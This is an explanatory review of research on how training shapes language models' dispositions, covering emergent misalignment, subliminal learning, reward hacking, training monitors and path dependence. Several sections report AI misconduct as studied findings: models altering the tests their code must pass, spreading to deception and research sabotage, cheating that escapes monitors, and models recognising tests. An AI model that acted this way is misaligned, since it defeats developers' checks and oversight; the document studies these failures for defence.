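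The theoretical argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code gives a token with probability p a label of −log₂ p bits, so likely tokens get shorter labels. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Lowering the loss therefore means compressing the training text into fewer bits. A network of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by fitting the patterns in the largest dataset.

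Suppose D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ is the much smaller set of alignment data, and D₃ is an even smaller set of new examples. Ji and colleagues prove that as D₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing both D₁ and D₂, but at very different rates:

rate of damage to D₂ ∝ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of damage to D₁

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the datasets. With a trillion tokens of pretraining text and a billion tokens of alignment data, the ratio is 1,000, so the new examples would disrupt what the model learned from the alignment data roughly a thousand times as much as what it learned from pretraining. The researchers compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches less.

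The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, each weighted by its size. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the fine-tuning loss usually has no term for the pretraining text. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which the researchers acknowledge is its main theoretical weakness. Because of these limitations, the case for elasticity in real models depends on experiments.

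Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards an earlier state than forwards to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They then trained later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backwards) and earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three datasets, though some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss does not by itself show that the model was returning to an earlier state more readily.

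In the other main experiment, which is more informative, the researchers first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers to users. They then trained them on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined more steeply. So did checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model, that had been through more pretraining.

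A model that has improved more has more improvement to lose, which could explain part of the speed of its decline but not why it ended up below the others. However, the new examples taught bad behaviour directly, so the models may have been learning something new rather than returning to what they learned in pretraining. A test with neutral examples would better distinguish between these possibilities.

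### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make a model's abilities easier to damage in later training, so pretraining text does not necessarily gain a stronger hold as its volume grows. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was the better base model, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3 trillion checkpoint on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Its results were no better than those of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

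To find out why, the researchers pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Extra pretraining at first improved the models faster than it made them fragile, but after a certain point the added fragility outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

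A simple linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives noise in the weights another way to cause errors. After noise with variance γ² in each weight, the loss changes by about

2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the number of inputs. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. A strong pattern with σ = 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 through noise, so learning it is clearly worthwhile. A weak pattern with σ = 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the network would have been better off without it. Every pattern weaker than 0.5 makes the noisy network worse.

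Developers can reduce the damage by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, but the model may then learn less of the new task. The effect may also depend on model size, since Springer and colleagues did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of pretraining. The small models do not have this problem because they all finished with a learning rate of zero.

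More pretraining made later training harder to control in both sets of experiments. Ji and colleagues' models lost newly learned behaviour, while Springer and colleagues' models lost abilities they had acquired in pretraining, so a longer run doesn't make everything in the base model more durable. Neither study measured traits such as honesty across complete training pipelines. Wen and colleagues' comparison of two Olmo checkpoints also suggests that the latest checkpoint is not always the best one to post-train.

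### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can affect much more than the task it teaches. For example, training on insecure code can lead to broad misconduct, known as emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants that had already been through safety training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) lists endorsements of rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny among the results. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not follow training on secure code.

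Later studies found the same effect in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. One of the two main explanations, the persona selection model, is that this training shifts the model towards a character who would give such advice. The other, stated in the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. If erosion were the whole explanation, a misaligned model should behave much like the base model it came from.

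Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, made this comparison with Qwen models of 32 billion parameters. They scored the harmlessness of each model's answers from 0 to 100 and compared the base model's scores with those of misaligned versions, question by question. The correlation averaged 0.30 on both the 1,414 everyday questions and the 320 questions about harmful topics. It was statistically significant in three of five models on the everyday questions and in six of seven on those about harmful topics.

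A correlation of 0.30 means that the base model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores. Typical scores also differed significantly between the two models in most cases. The base model therefore seems to influence the result but not determine most of it. Even this influence is uncertain, because any model may give harmful answers to some of the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with a base model from another family, which would show how much of the correlation is specific to the starting point.

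They also tried to predict which questions would get bad answers after the narrow fine-tuning, using the internal activity that each question produced beforehand. The predictor explained 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores. But they had to fit it to scores from the same fine-tuned model, so it shows that the information was present before the fine-tuning but doesn't forecast the outcome of a new run.

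The fine-tuning data also matter, and even good answers can cause problems. To avoid relying only on text written by other models, Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions with answers written by people. They made one dataset from the most upvoted answers and another from the most downvoted. Training on either dataset led to broader misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more of it. The result for the upvoted answers fits better with the loss of earlier safety training than with the model adopting a malicious persona.

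*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* examined whether a different training schedule could teach the narrow task without the side effects. The experiments covered 29 schedules, with one model and one dataset of risky financial advice. Misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell, so a developer would want a schedule that reached a low loss and left the model better aligned than the others did. The researchers compared every pair of runs with different losses to see whether the run with the lower loss also had the better alignment score on everyday questions.

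| Number of test questions | Largest apparent advantage in harmlessness |
|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 points |
| 50 | 10.2 points |
| 100 | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 4.1 points |

One schedule's large safety advantage over another on a 24-question test mostly disappeared as the test grew, as one would expect from noise. Changing the schedule is therefore unlikely to be a simple fix in this setting, though the team tested only LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

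### Where misalignment spreads

Askin and colleagues tested how far bad behaviour spreads from different kinds of training data. They built 12 datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on bad answers from one dataset at a time and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For example, a model trained to be a harmful medical tutor would be more likely to become harmful when tutoring finance than when summarising medical information. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, possibly because both involve telling someone what to do.

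Some prompts also leave more room for harmful answers than others. A model can easily give plausible but bad advice about a risky investment, but it is hard to write a summary of a mathematical passage that is both coherent and dangerous. A safety test made up mostly of mathematical summary tasks could miss a model that gives harmful advice.

The researchers also controlled the pretraining by building an artificial language and training a small model on it from scratch. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they labelled misaligned. They aligned the model to give the other kind, then trained it to give the misaligned kind in a single case. The change spread further from tasks that the model had learned well. For one hard task, it also spread further when the pretraining data contained more misaligned answers. This is direct evidence that pretraining can affect how a model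 responds to later bad data, but the labels were arbitrary and nothing in the artificial language was harmful.

Broad misalignment from a small dataset is easy to reverse if developers notice it. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers from nearly any of the 12 datasets, coherent harmful answers almost disappeared. The good answers did not have to match the task that had caused the misalignment.

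### Subliminal learning

Traits can also pass between models through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait, then trained a student model on the sequences. The student came to prefer owls too. Students also inherited misalignment from teachers through numbers, code and written reasoning. This effect, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning, depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model.

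The reason is that the same weights affect many outputs. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and the teacher then takes a small training step Δ that strengthens some trait. On an unrelated prompt, its outputs change by about JΔ, where J is the table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. The student trains to match those outputs, using squared error. If η is its learning rate, its first step is

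student's step = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. Since the teacher moved in the direction that most strengthens the trait, the student's trait must get stronger or stay the same.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its preference for owls is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights by 0.1. The student then learns to match the teacher's output on a number task, with a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows three ways that output could depend on the weights.

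| Output on the number task | Change in the teacher's output | Change in the student's a and b | Change in the student's preference for owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 2b | +0.30 | +0.03 and +0.06 | +0.09 |
| a − 2b | −0.10 | −0.01 and +0.02 | +0.01 |
| a − b | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the student's a moves in the wrong direction, but the change in b outweighs it. If the student started as a different model whose preference for owls was a − b, the step in the first row would lower that preference by 0.03. The guarantee therefore holds only if the two models' outputs depend on their weights in the same way, which a shared starting state ensures.

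This argument covers one very small step. It doesn't show how strong the trait will become over thousands of steps, or which words carry it. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Askin and colleagues, traced the transfer to the few positions in the text where a teacher's trait changes its prediction of the next token.

Askin and colleagues tested whether a developer could avoid the problem by having the student write its own training text. They compared three ways of learning from a misaligned teacher:

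- The student copies answers that the teacher wrote.
- The student matches all the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next tokens in those answers.
- The student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities of the tokens that the student chose.

Misalignment passed to the student in all three cases. It was stronger when the student wrote the answers than when it copied the teacher's, even though the training text then contained nothing written by the teacher. Changing the text while keeping the same teacher changed the amount of misalignment, but the topics and tasks it affected most still depended on the teacher. Checking that the training text is harmless is therefore not enough to make this kind of training safe.

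The student doesn't always end up with the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with teachers that preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. Early in training, the students' preferences shifted in broadly similar ways whichever teacher they had, and differences developed later. With the vermilion teacher, the student's preferences for red and scarlet eventually increased more than its preference for vermilion.

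### Reward hacking and its spread

Reinforcement learning gives developers less direct control over examples, because the model produces its own attempts and a program scores them. Sometimes the model engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by altering the tests its code is supposed to pass. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking could lead to wider misconduct. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists deception and sabotage of research among the behaviours it might spread to.

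The spread of misalignment from reward hacking resembles emergent misalignment from insecure code, except that the model produces the bad examples itself while being trained to earn reward. Filtering out the reward-hacking episodes afterwards may not help. Askin and colleagues cite work on realistic training pipelines in which this filtering did not remove the resulting misalignment.

Developers can use another program, called a monitor, to detect cheating and penalise it during training. But the monitor makes mistakes, and training rewards any form of cheating that it misses. A monitor that works at the start of training can therefore become useless later.

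Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that avoids the penalty. When a monitor detects cheating, GRAFT limits the resulting weight changes to a separate set of added parameters, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments, this deletion also removed forms of cheating that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. So far they have tried GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors.

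Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model aim for a high score. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on a way to measure whether it does. Researchers take checkpoints from different points in reinforcement learning and train each one on synthetic documents about what its grader favours and what another source, such as users or the law, calls for. They then test which of the two the model follows. vigji (2026) tried to replicate the shift towards the grader with Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* but did not find it.

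### How reinforcement learning selects traits

The starting state affects which behaviours reinforcement learning can reward, because a model has to try a behaviour before it can earn anything from it. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model uses some strategy in a share p of its attempts, and the strategy earns r more reward than the alternative. In a common idealised version of this training, its log-odds grow steadily with training time t:

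ln [p/(1 − p)] after training = ln [p/(1 − p)] before training + r × t

| Share of attempts at the start | Training needed to reach half of all attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 / r |
| 0.1% | 6.9 / r |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 / r |

A strategy that starts out 100 times rarer needs only about three times as much training to become common. In this calculation, a better starting state delays a rewarded strategy but doesn't prevent it.

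Real training uses a limited number of attempts, so rare strategies are less certain to spread. A run with 100 steps, 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt has 51,200 attempts. If a model uses a strategy once in a million attempts, and nothing else makes it more common, only about 5% of such runs would include it even once. In the other 95%, the reward could not directly reinforce it. The starting state can therefore matter much more in a short run than in a long one.

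Geodesic, a research group that works on pretraining and alignment, focuses on the model just before heavy reinforcement learning. A main idea in its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* is that behaviours that are already common gain an advantage because they are tried more often. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses another toy model to study when a model starts to reason about how to get reward. Training on a greater variety of tasks could offset the effect of making such reasoning rarer at the start. This is likely because a habit suited to one task is useless on others, whereas thinking about what the grader rewards can help on all of them.

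Experiments with simpler agents show that training history can also affect the result. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The agents' behaviour in these environments depended heavily on which features of the environment were most salient.

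A trait can spread during reinforcement learning in ways that the simplified calculation omits. Suppose answers that flatter the user earn an average reward of 0.6 and other answers earn 0.5. Training will then favour flattery, even if the developers wanted to reward only accuracy. Another trait might earn no extra reward but become more common because it shares some weights with a rewarded skill. A developer who sees only that a trait has increased can't tell which of these happened, and changing the rewards could fix the first problem but might do little about the second.

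In December 2026, researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to use measurements to settle a mostly qualitative debate about how traits change. The team reports that tests on several models and reinforcement-learning pipelines support the framework. If it also works on the largest models, developers could change whatever is making a misaligned trait more common, instead of penalising the trait once it appears.

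### Training a model to behave better

Post-training can also improve a model's dispositions well beyond the examples it was trained on. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward honesty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for people's welfare in realistic conversations about fields such as health, law and engineering. In these conversations, the model faced pressure or conflicting incentives. A small amount of this training improved the model's results on several other alignment tests.

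Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The trained model did better in fields the training had left out, and was harder to push into playing a bad character. Starting from two other open models, the same method produced much smaller improvements. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room for improvement.

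Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for post-training methods that reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each attempt trained a model for only about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The approach needs a good measure of each problem because the agents improve their methods by trying to raise scores on safety tests.

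How well alignment training carries over to new situations seems to depend on what it teaches. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several training methods on older Claude models. Training a model to give people advice about ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misconduct in a test set of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude also helped. When they instead trained on situations much like those in the test, the test score improved but results on separate audits did not.

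Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, was less optimistic in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with Askin and colleagues' finding that good examples of one task on one topic can restore a misaligned model's behaviour across many tasks. One possible explanation is that their models had already learned to behave well before the bad fine-tuning, so the good examples only had to bring that behaviour back. Giving a model a new trait may be much harder, but no experiment has yet directly compared this with restoring an old one.

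Developers would also benefit from knowing what a dataset will do before they train on it. The interpretability company Goodfire tried to predict, before a full training run, which behaviours Olmo 3's preference tuning would strengthen or suppress. It used public data and checkpoints from Ai2, the non-profit laboratory that makes Olmo, which described the work in September 2026.

The tuning made Olmo more capable but also more willing to answer harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to examples in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged compliance. It then tested changes to the data meant to reduce harmful compliance while keeping the gains in general ability.

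Goodfire's method also found a change that nobody had thought to test for. The preference data included requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the tuning made Olmo more willing to write such stories. The method could be useful for finding more serious side effects that nobody anticipates, but it requires access to the individual training examples, which most companies do not publish.

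## Whether a chosen starting state can fix a model's dispositions

Suppose a developer could pick any starting state it liked, for pretraining or for post-training. Would that settle the finished model's character? The case against runs as follows:

1. Developers specify the data and the loss, but not the structure that training produces.
2. Models with the same loss can have different dispositions.
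3. The outcome shifts with the random seed, the checkpoint and later training.
4. Small training runs do not reliably forecast what large ones will produce.
5. So choosing a starting state does not fix the finished model's dispositions.

The conclusion can mean two things. If P(d | s) is the probability that a model trained from starting state s ends up with disposition d, the two readings are

weak: P(d | s) < 1 for every available s

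strong: P(d | s) is about the same for every available s

The claim that a chosen starting state cannot fix a model's dispositions could mean that no starting state guarantees a disposition or, more strongly, that the choice gives developers no useful control. The weaker claim can be true even if the stronger one is false. Suppose 60% of training runs from one base model produced an honest assistant, and 95% of runs from another did. Neither base model would guarantee honesty, but developers could make it more likely by choosing the second.

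### Testing the premises

Few people dispute that developers leave a network's structure unspecified. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, build on this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". In an online supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that language models are understood less than a thousandth as well, though they say they did not calculate the figure.

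They also describe an experiment by the laboratory Transluce, one of the best results they had seen by the end of 2024. Researchers asked a small Llama model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it chose 9.11. Some of the strongest internal activity had previously been associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but noted that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

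*Why does gradient descent matter?* argues that because engineers don't understand the AIs they grow, they have "far less ability to shape how those AIs are going to behave". They surely have less control than Deep Blue's programmers had, but they can still have a lot of influence. Amodei also describes training as growth, but says that developers set the conditions that direct and shape it, even though the exact structure is unpredictable. Wang and Murfet, for example, got all 100 of their bracket-checking models to learn counting by changing the data. Even specifying the structure would not guarantee a model's behaviour, because later training could change a circuit that someone had written by hand.

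The second premise is also true. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT were within 1.2 percentage points of each other on a standard test, yet scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2% when subject and object were swapped. But the premise is only that dispositions can differ, and we can't infer from it how often they will. Developers can also add text that a model with one disposition predicts better than a model with another, so that the two no longer have the same loss. Stories about aligned AI have this effect for the situations they cover.

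The third premise is well supported, but much of the evidence for it counts against the strong conclusion. Two checkpoints from one Olmo run resisted 53% and 21% of prefilling attacks after identical post-training. In Chang and colleagues' study, patterns of jailbreak failures had a correlation of 0.984 between models that shared a base model and 0.811 between models that shared only a corpus, so the choice of base model mattered a great deal. Choosing the random initial weights gives developers much less control, since reusing a seed made models only slightly more alike.

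Later training can still undo a well-chosen starting state. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining. Post-training for helpfulness significantly weakened this compassion, as did reinforcement learning with a separate helpfulness dataset. Training on code preserved it in all the languages tested. The proposed explanation is that helpfulness training competes with compassion for the same internal representations, while training on code doesn't. If so, developers could protect a value by choosing later training that doesn't interfere with it. But nearly every commercial assistant needs helpfulness training. The result also comes from only one base model and one midtraining corpus.

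The fourth premise holds for many measures. Only 18 of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues reviewed followed a clean trend, and the advantage of early reflections in moral dilemmas grew from about 4 points to 19 between the two scales that Minder and colleagues tested. Poor forecasts prevent a developer from promising a result before an expensive run, but the developer can still measure the result afterwards.

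The weak conclusion therefore stands, and the third premise would be enough to support it. The strong conclusion conflicts with *Alignment Pretraining*, in which aligned stories reduced a base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Each condition had only one run, so the gap could in principle be luck. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and follow a normal distribution, 95% of chance differences between two runs will be smaller than

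1.96 × √2 × σ

For a 36-point gap to fall within that range, σ would have to be at least 13 points. The six-point increase from stories of misaligned AI would fall within it with a σ of only 2.2 points. Nobody has measured σ for this test, but 13 points would be a very large spread, so the aligned stories probably had a real effect.

### What a shift in the odds is worth

Advocates of teaching values early can concede that it guarantees nothing and claim only that it improves the odds. Aydin and colleagues point out that developers teach capabilities before values because the field happened to develop that way, not because research showed this order was best. They expect early values to become hard to separate from knowledge and skills. If so, later training could not easily remove the values without damaging the skills, which would weaken the third premise.

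Experiments support the more modest claim that a chosen starting state can influence a model's dispositions. In Minder and colleagues' study, early reflections improved choices in dilemmas only if the post-training answers matched the persona. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the finished model pretrained with aligned stories made misaligned choices 9% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

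Whether this is good enough depends on what one bad choice could do. If a model had a 9% chance of choosing badly on each of 20 independent occasions, it would do so at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 85%

This shows why a large improvement in an average may not reassure someone worried about a single catastrophic action. It is not a forecast, because real decisions are not independent and a model choosing between two written options is not acting as an agent.

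Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a model might behave well in training and then pursue something else once it has options it never had there. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope, he answered with the book's analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people with modern technology use contraception.

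Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book relies on "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies. The analogy gives no estimate of how often trained dispositions will fail. But the experiments that show developers have some control used models far too weak to test whether that control will last as models become much more capable. The disagreement is largely about this question, and neither side has direct evidence on it.

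Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution will be enough, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

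### Path dependence

How long a model's early values last depends partly on path dependence, which is how much the order of events in training affects the result, beyond the effects of the data and the loss. An argument from the alignment forums compares the extremes of high and low path dependence.

Suppose a network can learn either to answer honestly or to tell people what they want to hear, and whichever habit it learns first blocks the other. Training then has high path dependence. A developer can tell how the network will turn out by testing it halfway through training, and can decide the outcome by making it favour honesty from the start. But another developer using almost the same training setup might accidentally get a network that tells people what they want to hear.

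If path dependence is low, both networks would end up with the same dispositions, perhaps because a more efficient circuit forms late in training and replaces whichever habit came first. Developers would get consistent results even if their recipes differed slightly. But early tests would reveal little about the finished model, and the effects of early interventions would fade. If the late circuit were deceptive, every developer would end up with a deceptive model.

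The argument assumes that behaviour which persists during a run also tends to differ between runs. The people who proposed it left open whether that is true, and the two could vary separately:

| | Different runs agree | Different runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Early behaviour persists | An early test of one run is informative about the others | An early test is informative about that run only |
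| Early behaviour changes later | Developers have to test finished models, but the results carry over to other runs | Developers have to test every finished model |

Properties seem to differ in how consistently they appear across pretraining runs and in whether they persist. Induction heads form in run after run and remain. Weaknesses to particular jailbreaks differ between pretraining runs but largely persist through safety training, as we would expect if training is highly path dependent. The larger Olmo model's score on successive answers fell from 81% to 0% and recovered within a single run, so an early test of that behaviour would have been nearly useless.

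Path dependence can also vary with the training method, so developers might be able to choose how much of it there is. In a toy network that one forum commenter described, a penalty on large weights during roughly the first 100 steps still affected the result at least 5,000 steps later. Nobody knows whether honesty in a large language model behaves like this.

### Values that a program can check

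Even if early values last, a developer needs some way to find out which values the model has. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, note that Aydin and colleagues' proposal leaves this open. They suggest writing selected values as properties that a program can check, and using the checks throughout training as well as when the system acts. Each property has a priority, and some are strict rules. To compare two possible actions, the program does the following:

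1. If only one of the actions breaks a strict rule, it rejects that action.
2. Otherwise, it starts at the highest priority and counts how many properties each action violates at that level. It moves down until the counts differ, then chooses the action with fewer violations.
3. If the counts never differ, it reports that the values do not settle the question.

In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would violate protection of life (priority 100), and lying would violate truthfulness (priority 50). The program chooses the lie and records it as a violation, although nobody wrote an exception for lies that save lives. Developers could turn such results into training examples and use cases the program cannot decide to find gaps in their list of values.

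The order is strict, so one violation at priority 100 outweighs any number at priority 50. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that this may be too rigid. Their demonstration is a short C program, and they did not train a model with it.

A proof about such a program takes the chosen values and the program's description of the world as given. In the example, the program starts from the judgement that telling the truth would endanger a life. A real assistant would probably need a learned classifier to make such judgements, and developers don't specify the classifier's structure either. If the classifier missed 1% of manipulative messages, the checker would treat those messages as acceptable even though its reasoning was formally correct.

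Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of arbitrary language models with current techniques. They propose proving properties of parts with clear boundaries, such as tool calls and memory operations. For example, a system could refuse to run any dangerous command until a person has authorised it. This guarantee holds whatever the model's dispositions are, as long as the system correctly identifies dangerous commands. However, the model may still be disposed to act in ways the system prevents.

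### What a single large run can show

Without a proof, a developer has to estimate how reliable a training recipe is by repeating it. Suppose each run has the same independent probability p of failure, where failure means that the finished model exceeds some limit on an alignment audit. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

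p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table also gives the cost of pretraining that many 6.9-billion-parameter models, at the roughly 20,000 H100-hours per run in *Alignment Pretraining*.

| Runs, all without failure | Highest failure rate still possible | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20,000 |
| 3 | 63% | 60,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 200,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 1.18 million |
| 299 | 1% | 5.98 million |

These are upper limits, not estimates. Someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of the next run failing at 1 in 3 after one clean run, and 1 in 12 after ten. Evidence from similar recipes could justify more confidence, but only to the extent that it applies to this one.

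Comparing recipes takes more compute. Ten seeds for each of the four conditions in *Alignment Pretraining* would take 800,000 H100-hours. Training Olmo 3's larger base model took up to about 1.16 million processor-hours, so a well-funded laboratory could run the comparison. But a developer usually has only one frontier run rather than ten, and under the fourth premise it can't simply assume that this run will have the same failure rate as its small ones.

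Testing one model in a million conversations doesn't help with this problem, because the model still comes from a single training run. But the tests do measure the model that the developer intends to release, so having only one run limits what the developer can promise before training more than what it can learn afterwards. Testing can still miss rare behaviour, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

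### Conditions for starting the next run

Small runs are still useful if developers repeat them. Training each recipe with several seeds would show whether a new data mix makes a difference larger than chance, and training models of several sizes would help developers forecast how the next large model will behave.

Testing many checkpoints of the large run would give a developer more starting states to choose from. *LLM360 K2* (2025) shows that this is practical for capabilities. It reports results on 21 benchmarks for every checkpoint of a 65-billion-parameter model. It also discusses abilities that appeared and then disappeared, but presents these observations as interpretation rather than rigorously validated findings. Developers could test the same checkpoints for honesty or power-seeking, but many dispositions are hard to measure before post-training. Olmo 3's post-training took about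 9 days, so fully post-training five candidates one after another would take about as long as training the base model. A developer would first have to narrow the choice with quicker tests.

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many checkpoints, its score also tends to overstate how good it is. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and the test had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 5.6 points too high on average. The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new questions.

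A developer can also delay its next run until its safety work reaches some standard. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

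Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research, which leaves some time to test the model before using it to build its successor. Amodei recommends that legislation require at least 60 days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time.

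One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed the time and computing power for post-training anyway. Another described the delay as only one of several costly steps, including moving researchers to safety work. The transfers suggest more than a change of schedule, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company is satisfied with its own progress.

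A condition based on published test results would be easier to check. For instance, Anthropic could require ten small models trained with the new recipe to score below a stated limit on an audit that nobody had used during development. It could also require the previous large model's score to fall within the range forecast from smaller ones. About 800 H100s could pretrain all 40 models in the four-condition comparison in six weeks.
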